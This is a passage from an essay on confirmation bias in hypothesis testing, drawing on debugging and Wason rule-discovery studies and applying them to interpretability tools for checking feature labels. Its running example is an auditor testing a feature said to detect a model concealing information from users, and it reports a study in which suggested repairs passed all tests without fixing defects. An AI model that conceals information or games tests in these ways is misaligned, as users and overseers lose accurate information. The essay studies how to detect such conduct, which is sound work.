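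In the 20 sessions without help, participants wrote 27 explanations after watching the program, and three were correct. By the end they had written 38, of which 15 were correct. The median was two explanations per defect, even though these programs had only about 40 lines and the instructions encouraged people to list as many as possible. Participants who had a correct explanation before they could run the code had about five times the odds of fixing the defect.

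In the other sessions, participants were given either two places where the defect might be or two possible explanations with a way to test each when they first saw the code. In both cases, the first suggestion was wrong and the second was right.

| Help | Sessions in which the participant fixed the defect |
|---|---|
| None | 11 of 20 |
| Two possible locations | 13 of 20 |
| Two possible explanations | 16 of 20 |

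In Alaboudi and LaToza's study, the success rate rose from 55% to 80% with explanations. They also report that explanations made people six times as likely to succeed, but this figure is a ratio of odds, adjusted for the task and the participant's experience.

Being shown the possible locations had no significant effect on people's success and didn't lead them to more correct explanations. One participant said she could focus on the suspect lines but still wasn't sure how to fix them. Activation patching has the same limitation, since it can show where a model holds some information without showing what the model does with it. The experiment had too few sessions, though, to rule out a modest benefit from knowing the location.

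### Tools that suggest explanations or answer questions

In the experiment, one of the two explanations offered was always correct, but a real tool has to find the correct explanation. *Hypothesis-Based Debuggers* (Alaboudi, 2023) presents Hypothesizer, a tool that collects information about a defect, ranks possible explanations by relevance and gives a step-by-step plan for testing each. Developers fixed significantly more defects with it than with traditional debuggers and Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions.

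Alaboudi and LaToza proposed that such tools could draw on explanations other developers had recorded for similar defects. Interpretability researchers have no comparable collection of explanations they know to be right.

Another approach lets the developer ask about the failure without first guessing its cause. *Designing the Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2004) reports that half of all errors in one programming environment came from false assumptions programmers made while debugging earlier errors. The paper's tool, the Whyline, lets a programmer pick a question about what the program did or didn't do, then traces the events responsible.

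One participant was writing a version of Pac-Man in which the character should shrink when a ghost catches him. He didn't shrink, so she asked the Whyline why. It showed that he had already eaten the big dot, which stops the ghost from chasing him. Her code was right, and she had misread the game. Without the answer, she might have spent a long time looking for a defect that didn't exist.

Ko and Myers compared five people who used the Whyline, a debugging tool, with four from an earlier study who didn't. In six matching situations, the tool cut debugging time by a factor of almost eight. Its users completed an average of 3.2 of six tasks, compared with 2.25 for the other group. The sample is tiny, and Ko and Myers were still improving the tool between sessions.

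Ko and Myers later tested a Java version of the Whyline on two real bug reports. *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (2009) reports that Whyline users succeeded about three times as often as people with an ordinary debugger, and about twice as fast. According to LaToza (2017), the sample was 20 master's students.

The Whyline can answer such questions because it has the program's code and a record of every relevant step. Researchers can record every activation in a language model too, but the record consists of numbers whose meaning they are trying to discover.

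Causal Testing, a technique from Johnson, Brun and Meliou, is closer to an interpretability experiment. It finds runs of a program that differ slightly from the failing one and help isolate the cause, much as a researcher edits a prompt to see whether a feature still fires. In an experiment with 37 developers, it made them better at identifying the cause of a defect.

### Suggestions that pass every test

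Suggestions can also do harm. Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (*Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, 2024) gave 40 student developers real defects from open-source software, sometimes with a suggested repair. Some suggestions were deceptive, meaning they passed all the project's tests without properly fixing the defect.

When the suggestion was correct, 93.3% of participants repaired the defect. When it was deceptive, 67.5% submitted a wrong repair that passed the tests, even though participants rated deceptive suggestions as worse than correct ones. The odds of a proper repair were 65% lower with a deceptive suggestion than with only the tests. Eladawy and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience helped.

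An earlier experiment with 95 participants, *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*, also found that people given low-quality patches did worse than people told only where the defect was.

### Which findings carry over to interpretability

A tester can compare a program's behaviour with its specification and usually gets a clear pass or fail. An interpretability researcher often has no specification and no clear result. Nobody designed the auditor's feature to detect concealment, so it has no specification, and a weak activation could count for or against her label. A developer can also fix the defect and see whether the failure disappears, whereas a successful ablation may fit several explanations.

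These numbers don't apply directly to interpretability. The four-to-one ratio depends on how software researchers define a positive test. Čaušević and colleagues' negative tests had a high yield because programmers had already handled the specified cases. No one trained the model to make the auditor's label true, so her positive tests may still expose many mistakes.

The habit behind the ratio probably carries over to interpretability research. Testers took their ideas from the specification and tested what it described, and a researcher can rely on a feature's label in the same way. "Fires when the model conceals information" describes only when the feature should fire, so the first tests that come to mind are positive ones. A fuller hypothesis would also state when the feature should not fire. Fuller specifications reduced testers' preference for positive tests but did not eliminate it,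 so a fuller hypothesis is unlikely to be enough.

Eladawy and colleagues' result probably applies to feature labels that a language model writes. Such a label may predict the feature's behaviour on every example a researcher has and still be wrong, and her experience may not stop her from accepting it.

The debugging studies also suggest that having too few explanations is as serious a problem as choosing poor tests. Participants thought of about two explanations for a 40-line program, and most were wrong. Researchers who study a model with billions of parameters have no reason to expect better first guesses, and they can't design a test to discriminate between explanations until they have a second one. Alaboudi and LaToza's participants did much better when they were given two explanations. But one of the two was always correct, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of comparing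 explanations from the benefit of being given the right one.

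## Ways to get people to run disconfirming tests

Experiments on Wason's number task show more clearly than the debugging study what helps people test their hypotheses. In some, psychologists only told people to look for refutations. In others, they gave people a specific alternative hypothesis or a way to find one.

### Orders to disconfirm

In 1980, Ryan Tweney and colleagues told students working on the number task to try to prove themselves wrong. *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* (Branchini, Burro and Bianchi, 2023) quotes an example from the instructions. A student who suspects that the rule is "three equal numbers" should try something like 5-7-9, because if it fits the rule, her hypothesis is wrong. *When Falsification Fails*, by Garavan, Doherty and Mynatt, reports that students who received such instructions tried more triples of this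 kind but solved the problem no more often. Teaching students to consider several hypotheses at once didn't help either.

Other results are more favourable. In *A Comparison of Disconfirmatory, Confirmatory and Control Strategies on Wason's 2-4-6 Task*, Gorman and Gorman (1984) told some people to confirm their guesses and others to disconfirm them, and gave the rest no strategy. Those told to disconfirm solved the task significantly more often. A similar instruction helped groups looking for the rule behind a card game. But *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* recounts that when Michael Gorman and colleagues tried the instruction with a harder number rule in 1987, it helped only people who were looking for two rules at once.

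People who follow an instruction to try to disprove their guess may still not expect to be wrong. *Hypothesis Falsification in the 2-4-6 Number Sequence Test* (Cowley-Cunningham, 2015) describes a 1996 experiment in which Fenna Poletiek asked people for their best guess and told them to try to get it rejected. Of their first triples, 54% were negative tests (triples that didn't fit the guess) that they expected to get a "no", which would have supported the guess, and only 6% were negative tests that they expected to get a "yes".

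Telling students to disconfirm a hypothesis also doesn't show them which negative test to try. Vallee-Tourangeau and New point out in *Rational Hypothesis-Testing Strategies in a Rule Discovery Task* (1998) that 1-7-23 is a far more informative test of "even numbers increasing by two" than 6-4-2.

### Looking for two rules

Tweney's group had more success when they changed the task. They told students to find two rules, called DAX and MED, and answered each triple with one of those names instead of "yes" or "no". Rising triples were DAX and all others were MED, so the students received the same information as before. Yet 60% found the DAX rule at their first announcement, compared with the usual 20% or so. In Gorman's 1987 study, where the hidden rule was "three different numbers", 88% succeeded with two rules and 21% with one.

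According to Garavan and colleagues, the students with two rules mostly tried to confirm their two hypotheses, and ran fewer disconfirming tests than the students told to disconfirm. Suppose a student thinks that DAX means "increasing by two" and MED means "uneven gaps". She tries 1-2-9 to support her idea about MED, and the answer "DAX" refutes both ideas. Her positive test of the MED hypothesis was also a negative test of the DAX hypothesis, and she could run it without doubting either one.

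Psychologists first suspected that looking for two rules helped because "MED" was easier to learn from than "no". But Maggie Gale and Linden Ball found that people looking for two rules also made good use of triples with negative labels. The two rules don't have to cover every case between them, either. In a 1995 experiment, Frédéric Vallée-Tourangeau and colleagues told some people that a triple could be DAX, MED or neither, and the benefit remained.

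Gale and Ball's 2012 experiment gives the best clue to when looking for a second rule helps. All participants looked for two rules, DAX and MED, and were shown 2-4-6 as an example of DAX, but the example of MED varied. About 75% succeeded when it was 6-4-2, 34% when it was 9-8-1 and 20% when it was 4-4-4. The DAX rule is about order, and 6-4-2 differs from 2-4-6 only in order. The 9-8-1 example also differs in spacing, and 4-4-4 draws attention to whether the numbers are equal. So a second rule helps little if its example points people towards the wrong difference. Gale and Ball could choose a good example because they knew the answer.

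### Thinking in opposites

Branchini and colleagues taught people to find such contrasts themselves. They showed each person in the training group a row of three shapes and listed what the shapes had in common, such as straight sides. They explained that trying shapes with curved sides would show whether straight sides matter. If the curved shapes also fit the rule, straight sides are irrelevant. Each person then did the same with 2-4-6, writing down one property at a time, naming its opposite and using the opposite to make a triple.

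Of the 60 people with this training, 78% found the rule within three announcements, compared with 37% of the 60 people without it. On the first announcement, 27 people with the training found the rule, compared with three without it. But three out of 60 is only 5%, well below the usual 20%, so an unusually weak comparison group may account for part of the difference.

*Thinking in opposites* (2025) added a group of 60 people who listed the properties but not their opposites. Only 38% succeeded, so careful attention to the example isn't enough. The other two groups had exactly the same success rates as in 2023. The studies may therefore share participants, so the second shouldn't count as an independent replication.

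The training mainly led people to try descending triples, such as 6-4-2, and to try them sooner. They did not try more triples with uneven gaps. This is surprising, because a descending triple can't refute "increasing by two". But it can make a student notice that the order of the numbers might be the whole rule. The training seems to have worked more by helping people think of the right hypothesis than by helping them refute the wrong one.

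This method would suit the auditor with the concealment feature. In all her first transcripts, the model has a secret and keeps it, the topic is money, and the wording is evasive. Reversing whether the model keeps the secret gives a conversation in which it reveals the secret, which is the test she needed. She could have written that test without thinking that the feature might respond to confidential material instead of concealment.

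### Testing someone else's hypothesis

Cowley-Cunningham asked 32 members of the public to test the hypothesis "even numbers ascending in twos". She told half of them that the hypothesis was their own and the other half that it belonged to an imaginary participant called Peter. People ran more negative tests of Peter's hypothesis (46% of tests, against 25% for their own) and more often expected a negative test to refute it (32% against 7%), but neither difference was statistically significant. They were significantly more likely to reject the hypothesis when it was Peter's. The paper's rejection percentages are inconsistent, but its test statistic fits 10 of 16 people rejecting Peter's hypothesis and 4 of 16 rejecting their own.

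Competition had a less useful effect. In another experiment with 32 people, half learned that an opponent was testing the same hypothesis. In this group, 62% of tests were negative, compared with 21% in the other group. But the people with an opponent expected most of their negative tests to support the hypothesis, and they tended to ignore the results that refuted it.

In a third experiment, Cowley-Cunningham told some people the true rule before they tested Peter's hypothesis. Ninety per cent of their tests were negative ones that they expected to refute it, compared with 22% among people who didn't know the rule. So people can easily design a refuting test when they know what else the rule might be. Similarly, Farris and Revlin (1989) found in *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* that students consistently tried to disconfirm hypotheses when they only had to assess them, but not when they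 also had to come up with them.

### Making a "no" worth having

Vallee-Tourangeau and New changed what people stood to gain from each answer. They turned the three numbers into quantities of three chemicals. In one story, the mixture 2-4-6 had killed a plague-carrying rat, and people had to work out which mixtures were lethal to save a city. In the other, 2-4-6 had killed an elephant calf it was meant to cure of a parasite. The lethal mixtures were the rising triples in both stories, so a "yes" was good news in the first and bad news in the second.

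Sixteen of the 31 people with the elephant story found the rule, compared with eight of the 31 with the rat story. The elephant group tried more mixtures (12.3 on average, against 7.5), and 62% of their mixtures were harmless, against 33%. They also tried more kinds of non-rising triple, but not reliably more rising triples with uneven gaps. As with the opposites training, people gained mainly by exploring cases outside the rule. *Utilities in the 2-4-6 task* (Vallee-Tourangeau, 2012) reports the same pattern in a later experiment.

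*Can Cognitive Discovery Be Incentivized With Money?* (Osborn Popp, Newell and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments on a related task, in which people learn the rule that sorts objects into categories. Paying them for the right answer had no effect on whether they discovered the rule. A bonus for a correct audit might likewise change little. An auditor may search more widely if she has a use for cases where the feature doesn't activate, for instance because the developer needs to know which conversations won't trigger the alarm.

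### What the successful remedies have in common

| Remedy | What it gives the tester | Success with it | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to disconfirm | A goal | Mixed results | About 20% |
| Two rules, DAX and MED | A second hypothesis to confirm | 60% | About 20% |
| Two rules, with 6-4-2 as an example of MED | A contrast on the right property | About 75% | About 20% with 4-4-4 as the example |
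| Opposites training | A way to produce contrasts | 78% | 37% |
| Elephant story | A reason to want a "no" | 52% | 26% |

The rates come from separate experiments with different stopping rules, so small differences between them mean little. But the remedies that work reliably all lead people to particular cases they would otherwise have skipped, while simply telling people to disconfirm their hypothesis leaves them to find those cases themselves.

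Giving people a concrete alternative hypothesis, or a procedure for finding one, seems to help more than telling them to refute their own. Telling people to think of several hypotheses did not help in Tweney's experiment. They may think only of slight variations on their first idea, such as "even numbers increasing by two" and "numbers increasing by two".

People can also succeed with their usual habit of testing examples that fit their hypothesis, if the task allows those tests to fail. In a 2001 experiment, Sandrine Rossi and colleagues presented 2-4-6 as a triple that broke the rule, which was "decreasing numbers". People often guessed "ascending odd numbers", tried triples such as 3-5-7 and were told "no". More than half got the rule right the first time they announced one.

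### The case for confirming first

In the number task, a student loses nothing by abandoning a wrong hypothesis and can think of another within seconds. This is seldom true in research. To imitate research more closely, Clifford Mynatt, Michael Doherty and Tweney built a computer "universe" in which people fired particles past shapes and tried to work out the laws of motion. Invisible boundaries around some of the shapes deflected the particles.

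Telling people to disconfirm their hypotheses had already failed in a 1977 experiment by the same psychologists, although people who looked for refutations unprompted did better than those who looked for confirmation. In the 1978 experiment, which used the harder universe, half of the participants were taught at length about the value of refutation, but most participants still tried to confirm their ideas. The few who readily gave up a hypothesis after a disconfirming result understood the universe's laws less well at the end than at the start.

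Garavan and colleagues tested the order again with 20 science undergraduates and a larger universe. Half the students learned to think of several hypotheses and try to refute each one, and practised on the number task. The others received equally long instructions that mentioned neither idea. All the students then experimented for two hours.

The students without the special instructions did better on all three measures. Across the group of ten, they identified laws 27 times, compared with eight times for the group trained to refute. The study was small, and it combined two pieces of advice, so it can't show which one hurt performance. Garavan and colleagues suggest that the trained students had too much to keep in mind, became absorbed in refuting hypotheses for its own sake, and gave disconfirming results too much weight.

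One student suspected, correctly, that something invisible surrounded a white rectangle. To try to refute the idea, he fired a particle through the rectangle from close by. The particle wasn't deflected, and after two more shots he dropped the idea. He had wrongly assumed that the boundary would affect a particle that started inside it. An auditor who overlooks a backup component can likewise reject a correct hypothesis after an ablation.

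Tweney later proposed that people should seek confirmation while they still know little about a problem, however long they have worked on it, and seek refutation once they know more. A vague idea such as "the shapes do something to the particles" doesn't yet predict enough to be refuted. Many of the students' tests helped add detail to ideas like this, and Garavan and colleagues argue that such tests are neither positive nor negative.

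Kevin Dunbar's 1993 experiments on gene regulation offer some evidence that people's goals affect whether they discover an alternative to their first hypothesis. He first taught 20 people about genes that switch other genes on (activation), then gave them a problem in which the genes switched others off (inhibition). Thirteen still believed in activation at the end, and three more kept part of the idea. The disconfirming results first appeared in tests that people had designed to confirm activation. Those who solved the problem set a new goal of explaining these results, while the others tried to make the activation hypothesis fit them. In a second experiment, Dunbar added a gene that worked by activation. People could then confirm their first idea, and more of them went on to discover inhibition.

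There is still little evidence for Tweney's proposal. Garavan and colleagues tried to test it by giving half of their students a wall map of 25 completed experiments, which should have put them at a later stage. The map had no effect, but many students hardly looked at it, so the experiment was not a fair test of the proposal. The proposal is consistent with Klayman and Ha's case for positive tests, which can also reveal what a better hypothesis must explain.

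### Noisy results

Garavan and colleagues expect early refutation to do more harm when results are noisy, but they couldn't test this because their universe was perfectly predictable. The best evidence on noise comes from working laboratories. *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004) analysed recordings of 12 meetings at three leading molecular biology laboratories. The scientists discussed 417 results, 223 of which contradicted their predictions.

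At first, the scientists blamed the method for 196 of the 223 unexpected results, suspecting the wrong incubation temperature, for example, and offered a theoretical explanation for only 27. But they followed up 154 of these results, and 84 appeared again. They explained 51 of those 84 by changing their theory and 33 by faulting the method.

This caution looks sensible. The scientists knew that their experiments often went wrong, and nearly half of the unexpected results they followed up did not reappear. If they had revised their theories every time, many of the revisions would have been based on errors. It is more worrying that they usually went straight from an expected result to the next experiment. A faulty method can also produce the predicted result, and they were much less likely to notice when it did.

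Fugelsang and colleagues then tested 32 people on noisy data. Each person read a theory about whether a red pill should affect mood, then saw 40 patients one at a time and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the pill caused happiness. In some cases the pill raised the chance of happiness by 70 percentage points, and in others by 30. Ratings were 2.03 points higher with the stronger evidence than with the weaker when the theory made an effect plausible, but only 1.27 points higher when it did not. The difference was statistically detectable after 10, 20 and 30 patients but not after 40, so people seem to give more weight to data that conflict with a theory as the data accumulate.

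An auditor who tests a hypothesis by intervening on a model can give it up too early or keep it too long. Suppose that noise makes a correct hypothesis fail any given test 5% of the time. If she drops a hypothesis at its first failure, she has a 40% chance of dropping a correct one within ten tests. But she will never drop a wrong one if she blames every failure on noise. Repeating a failed test helps, because a correct hypothesis would fail twice in a row only 0.25% of the time if the failures were independent. They may not be, since a backup component may compensate for an ablated feature every time, so she should repeat the test with a different method.

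### Trained scientists

Scientific training offers limited protection against confirmation bias. Garavan and colleagues describe a 1977 study in which Michael Mahoney and Bobby DeMonbreun gave reasoning problems to 30 scientists with doctorates and 15 Protestant ministers, and found no difference in skill. The samples were too small to rule out a modest advantage for the scientists. According to Mahoney's *Publication Prejudices*, most scientists in a national sample strongly preferred confirmatory experiments, and over half did not recognise that a hypothesis is false if it implies something false. In a 1983 study of 72 scientists, nearly half made the same mistake.

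These are tests of abstract logic, and people often reason better about familiar matters, such as the rule about drinking beer. The biologists did revise their theories when disconfirming results kept appearing. Whatever kinds of test they preferred, their tests could fail, unlike the positive tests Wason's students ran.

The number task may also make people look worse at testing hypotheses than they are. Schroyens and colleagues argue that most people fail because the experimenter appears to have chosen 2-4-6 for a reason, so they assume its obvious features matter. People did better when the same triple did not seem deliberately chosen. The texts that activate a feature most strongly can mislead an auditor in a similar way.

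None of these experiments tested the DAX and MED format or the opposites training on working scientists, so nobody knows how much either would help them. Unlike the biologists, interpretability researchers don't have long experience of how often their methods fail. A researcher who uses a new steering method can't tell from experience whether a surprising result is probably an error. She can find out how often the method gives misleading results by first trying it on small models whose mechanisms she already knows.

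## Tool designs that prompt disconfirming tests

The remedies that helped people with the number task led them to cases they would otherwise have skipped. Software can do the same, because researchers tend to start from the cases their tools display. At present, these tools mostly display cases where the feature fires.

### What a feature page leaves out

Researchers often look up features on Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each feature. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site's data for Gemma 2, an open Google model, come from 36,864 pieces of text, each 128 tokens long. A language model labels each feature using the texts on which the feature fires most strongly. The site also has samples of weaker firings, but the label isn't based on them.

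Those texts contain about 4.7 million tokens. A feature that fires on one token in a thousand will fire about 4,700 times, so a list of the top twenty shows 0.4% of its firings. The list leaves out the weak firings and every text on which the feature doesn't fire, including any concealments that the auditor's feature misses. A longer list of top examples won't help much. *Circuit Insights* (2025) cites earlier work in which using more than five to ten top examples did little to improve labels.

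In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often features fail to fire on texts that closely resemble their own examples. They gave a language model 15 snippets on which a feature fired, asked it for ten similar ones and checked whether the feature fired on those. Of 1,347 features whose labels had scored at least 0.9 on a standard test, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new snippets, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

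To check that the new snippets were fair tests, people compared some of them with a feature's real examples without knowing the source of each. They rated 79% of the snippets that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from its examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of real examples. So about 6% of these features fail to activate on at least half of the cases they seem to cover. The share could be higher among features in general, because Tian and colleagues excluded about four in five of those they sampled, mostly rare features and ones that need a long context to activate.

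### Samples from across the range

One remedy is to show weaker firings as well as the strongest. *Circuit Insights* describes a method that draws 15 examples at random from a feature's 1,000 strongest firings, but if the feature fires 4,700 times, all 15 still come from about the strongest fifth. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides the whole range of firings into quarters and gives the labelling model five examples from each, along with the ten strongest.

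Li and colleagues' tool, ConceptViz, plots the texts that don't fit a feature's label. It ranks texts by how strongly the feature fires and by how closely their meaning matches the label, so a text that ranks high on one and low on the other stands out. In a demonstration, a user examining a feature labelled as responding to plants noticed that it fired strongly on a text that matched the label poorly, in which "plant" meant a factory.

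The user then entered more text containing the word "plant", and steered the model with the feature after a prompt about a beautiful garden. Both were positive tests. A sentence about ferns that didn't use the word would have helped show whether the feature responds to the word or the topic. In a second demonstration, a user tried contrasting examples. The feature fired on Harry Potter but not on Hercules or Sun Wukong, so it responded to characters from entertainment franchises and not to heroes in general.

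Twelve students rated the part of ConceptViz containing this plot 4.42 out of 5 on average for helping them understand features. But Li and colleagues didn't check whether the students' conclusions were right, or compare the students with people using an ordinary feature page. The plot may also work badly for a label like "concealment", since a conversation in which the model leaves out a fee may contain no words about hiding things.

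Tools can also show the strongest and weakest examples side by side. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) compares this display with others for image features, including edited images in which the feature is stronger or weaker. It has a language model use each display to predict which of two new images will activate the feature more, so it doesn't test how people use the displays. The weakest examples are probably a poor contrast, because most images don't activate a given sparse feature and most of those are unrelated to its label.

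### Scoring a label on silent texts

Software can also check a label before anyone relies on it. Delphi, a library from the research group EleutherAI, uses one language model to write a label, then tests whether a model can use that label to predict which sentences activate the feature. The post *automating interpretability with agents 2* reports that 38% of 50 Delphi labels failed a manual check. Some were too broad or too narrow, and others were factually wrong or unreadable.

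How well such a score detects a bad label depends on the texts it uses. Two of the invented versions of the concealment feature illustrate this. One fires on all confidential material, and the model conceals something in a fifth of those conversations. The other fires only when the model conceals a price, which happens in 2% of conversations, although the model conceals something in 10%. Suppose a judge correctly decides whether the label "concealment" fits each of 100 texts, 50 on which the feature fires and 50 on which it does not.

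| Texts used for scoring | Score if the feature responds to confidential material | Score if it responds to concealed prices |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest firings and random silent texts | 100% | 96% |
| Random firings and random silent texts | 60% | 96% |
| Random firings and silent texts that resemble them | 60% | 50% |

The first row rests on the assumption that the strongest firings all involve concealment, and the last row on the assumption that the texts in the price example where the feature doesn't fire all conceal other things. Sampling firings at random shows that the label is too narrow for the first feature. But a label that covers five times as many conversations as it should still scores 96% unless the test includes texts that resemble the ones where the feature fires but don't activate it.

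*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) found that automatic feature labels tend to be too broad. Texts on which the feature doesn't fire were better at exposing this when they were chosen for their similarity to texts on which it does. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* chooses texts on which the feature doesn't fire but another feature with a similar direction does, and has two language models score each other's labels.

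A label can pass all these tests and still fit many other features. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined labels that experts had written for 722 features and found that 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" was the label for 101 of them. The label could still be correct for several of these, since they came from two models and many layers. Shared labels matter if the auditor treats one "concealment" feature as the only one and builds an alarm on it.

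McCann proposes a discriminating test but hasn't run it. Each trial uses a pair of texts, one that activates the feature but not a similar feature, and one that does the reverse. A judge who has only the label must decide which text fits it better. If the label fits both features equally well, the judge will be right about half the time. With eight similar features and four pairs for each, the test would take roughly 32 times as much work as an ordinary score.

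### Counterexamples written by a model

If the data contains no revealing text, a language model can write some. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* to test features that fire much more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Earlier researchers had taken such features to represent reasoning.

Ma and colleagues first inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45–90% of the features across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For the features it did not activate, a language model then wrote two kinds of counterexample. Negative tests were ordinary text in the style of reasoning, such as a complaint about a coffee machine that began with "Okay". Positive tests were real reasoning reworded without changing its meaning. None of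 the features the researchers examined passed both tests.

This standard is demanding because a feature failed the first test if any of several ways of inserting the words worked, and a language model asked to find a counterexample will probably find one for most labels. One counterexample shows that a label doesn't always hold, but estimating how often it fails requires a random sample.

Older tools for testing language software used similar ideas. Errudite, which Tongshuang Wu and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets a researcher write a guess about a model's errors as a search query. The query retrieves every matching case, including those the model got right, and the researcher can rewrite the inputs to test the suspected cause. Someone who looks only at errors can miss counterexamples, much as an auditor who looks only at firings can. In a user study, Errudite helped people test and revise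 their beliefs about why a model failed.

Marco Tulio Ribeiro and Scott Lundberg introduced AdaTest in 2022. In it, a language model suggests test cases while a person selects the useful ones and steers the search towards failures. Ribeiro and Lundberg reported that users were five to ten times as effective at finding bugs with AdaTest as with existing methods. A 2023 successor, AdaTest++, lets people follow up their own hypotheses by requesting tests in plain language. These results may not carry over to testing feature labels, because a person can usually see when a model's answer is wrong but can't tell from a feature's firing alone whether it contradicts the label.

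### Predicting before looking

A tool could also hide the result of a test until the researcher enters a prediction, which would make it harder to reinterpret an unwelcome answer. ConceptViz instead displays a feature's activations when the user enters a text.

Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues came close to this design in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (2023), which covers methods that highlight the important parts of an input. They worried that a doctor who sees fat in the liver highlighted will assume the model has learned to recognise fatty liver. In their method, the user first writes an exact rule. For example, if a road image contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, at least 80% of the importance should fall on the crossing. Software then calculates how often the rule holds.

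The rule prevents the user from deciding afterwards what counts as a match. But this calculation covers only images that meet the condition, so it includes only positive tests. If the crossing receives equal importance when no pedestrian is present, the score won't show it. A form for predictions should therefore also include a field for where the user expects no effect. Cinà and colleagues tried the method on datasets but didn't test whether it changes what users believe.

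*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital's trial of a system that predicts cerebral palsy from videos of infants. The clinicians saw each prediction only after they had decided on treatment. They came to trust the system because they could check its predictions against their own assessments, and they didn't need an explanation of how it worked internally. But the trial involved nine infants, the clinicians saw the predictions late to protect the infants, and the study didn't measure whether deciding first improved the clinicians' judgement.

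### Evidence for and against each explanation

Most decision aids recommend an answer and then justify it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed an alternative called evaluative AI, which presents evidence for and against each plausible answer and leaves the decision to the user. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) demonstrates the idea with a tool that does this for skin cancer diagnoses. It uses a measure called weight of evidence, which compares how probable a result is under one explanation and under its rivals:

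weight = log [P(result | explanation) / P(result | rivals)]

A feature page could do the same for rival labels. Suppose the auditor thinks the feature would fire on a confidential prompt 95% of the time, whether it responds to concealment or to confidential material. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so her twenty successful prompts have a weight of zero. Now suppose the model tells a user the user's own password and the feature fires. She might give that result a probability of 5% if the feature responds to concealment and 95% if it responds to confidential material, which is a ratio of 19 to 1 against concealment. But these probabilities would only be her estimates.

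Two experiments in 2024 tested evaluative AI on members of the public, using simple prediction models. In *From Evidence to Decision*, 302 people judged whether 12 houses were low, medium or high in price. The model's predictions were wrong for half of the houses.

| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Forecast error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
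| A recommendation and an explanation | 74% | 18% | 0.29 |
| An explanation without the recommendation | 54% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Evidence for and against each price range | 53% | 24% | 0.27 |

Hiding the recommendation seems to account for nearly all of the fall in misplaced agreement, since people who saw only an explanation did about as well on that measure. The evidence for each option mainly helped people use the model when it was right, and didn't protect them when the evidence was misleading. In a follow-up where people explained their choices, everyone who saw the misleading evidence for one house chose the wrong price range. An auditor would have the same problem if her display included a steering result from a dormant pathway.

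Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from letting people click to see evidence on both sides of a question. In the experiment, 375 people estimated whether each of four strangers earned more than the median income. The average forecast error was 0.230 for people who could click to see the evidence, 0.200 for people with no help, and 0.185 for people who saw the evidence automatically. None of these differences was statistically significant.

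### Controls and logs in experiment software

Interventions need similar support, because the easiest ones to run are often positive tests. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes tools on Neuronpedia that let auditors edit a model's activations and watch its behaviour change. In a comparison from August 2026, *MURANO* (Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) found documented support on the site for steering but not for activation patching. Visitors can therefore easily test whether a feature is sufficient for a behaviour, but they have no equally easy way to test whether the model carries the relevant information in that feature.

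Makou and colleagues built Murano, which combines recording, patching, ablation and steering in one pipeline. In one example, Murano needs 13 statements of code to find a feature related to California and steer with it, compared with 24 using an existing library. At high steering strength, the outputs for all four test prompts collapsed into repetitions of "California" or "Sacramento". Makou and colleagues conclude that steering this strongly can overwhelm the model, and they don't claim to have shown control of the topic. Their example doesn't include runs with random directions for comparison, and they don't describe a step that adds such runs automatically.

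Each step in Murano lists the results it needs, and the pipeline checks that they exist before running the step. Developers could make these controls the default by writing a scoring step that requires outputs from random directions of the same length.

Murano can save its results, but it doesn't keep a full log. If two steps in a pipeline store their results under the same name, the later result replaces the earlier one, although the user gets a warning. A researcher who tries four ablation methods this way could end up with a record of only the last. A better log would add an entry for every run, including failed and abandoned ones, with its hypothesis and prediction. Makou and colleagues haven't tested whether Murano helps users make fewer mistakes.

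### Prompts that people ignore

All these additions take time, and people may click past them. In Kornowicz's experiment, only 57 of the 91 people who had to click for evidence opened both sides every time, even though they could earn a bonus for accuracy. They also took about ten seconds longer per estimate than people with no help. Kornowicz describes an earlier experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which people saw a recommendation only on request or after a wait. This made them less likely to follow bad advice but didn't improve their decisions overall.

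The objection is strongest against optional prompts, because people under time pressure tend to run positive tests and are probably also the most likely to skip a prompt. It is weaker against defaults. A feature page can show similar inputs that don't activate the feature beside the top examples without requiring a click, and software can test random directions in the background. The house-price experiment found no difference in completion time between people who saw evidence for each option and people who saw a recommendation. Questions that need thought, such as what result would refute the label, could appear only when a researcher changes her hypothesis or prepares to report it.

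Researchers have tested evaluative AI, Errudite and AdaTest on users, but the work on feature labels described here mostly measures how well language models predict activations. A fairly simple direct test would be to build features with known triggers, attach plausible but wrong labels to half of them, and give some auditors an ordinary feature page and others a page that includes inputs that activate the feature weakly and similar inputs that don't activate it. Researchers could then compare how many wrong labels each group accepted, how many correct ones it rejected and how long it took.

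## When AI agents run the experiments

Language models already write many feature labels, and some now also plan the experiments the labels are based on. An interpretability agent is a language model that chooses a test, runs it through software, reads the result and chooses the next test. If it mostly runs positive tests, it can make the same mistake on every feature it labels. Researchers can measure this habit with rule-discovery tasks, because they know the right answer.

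### Language models on number rules

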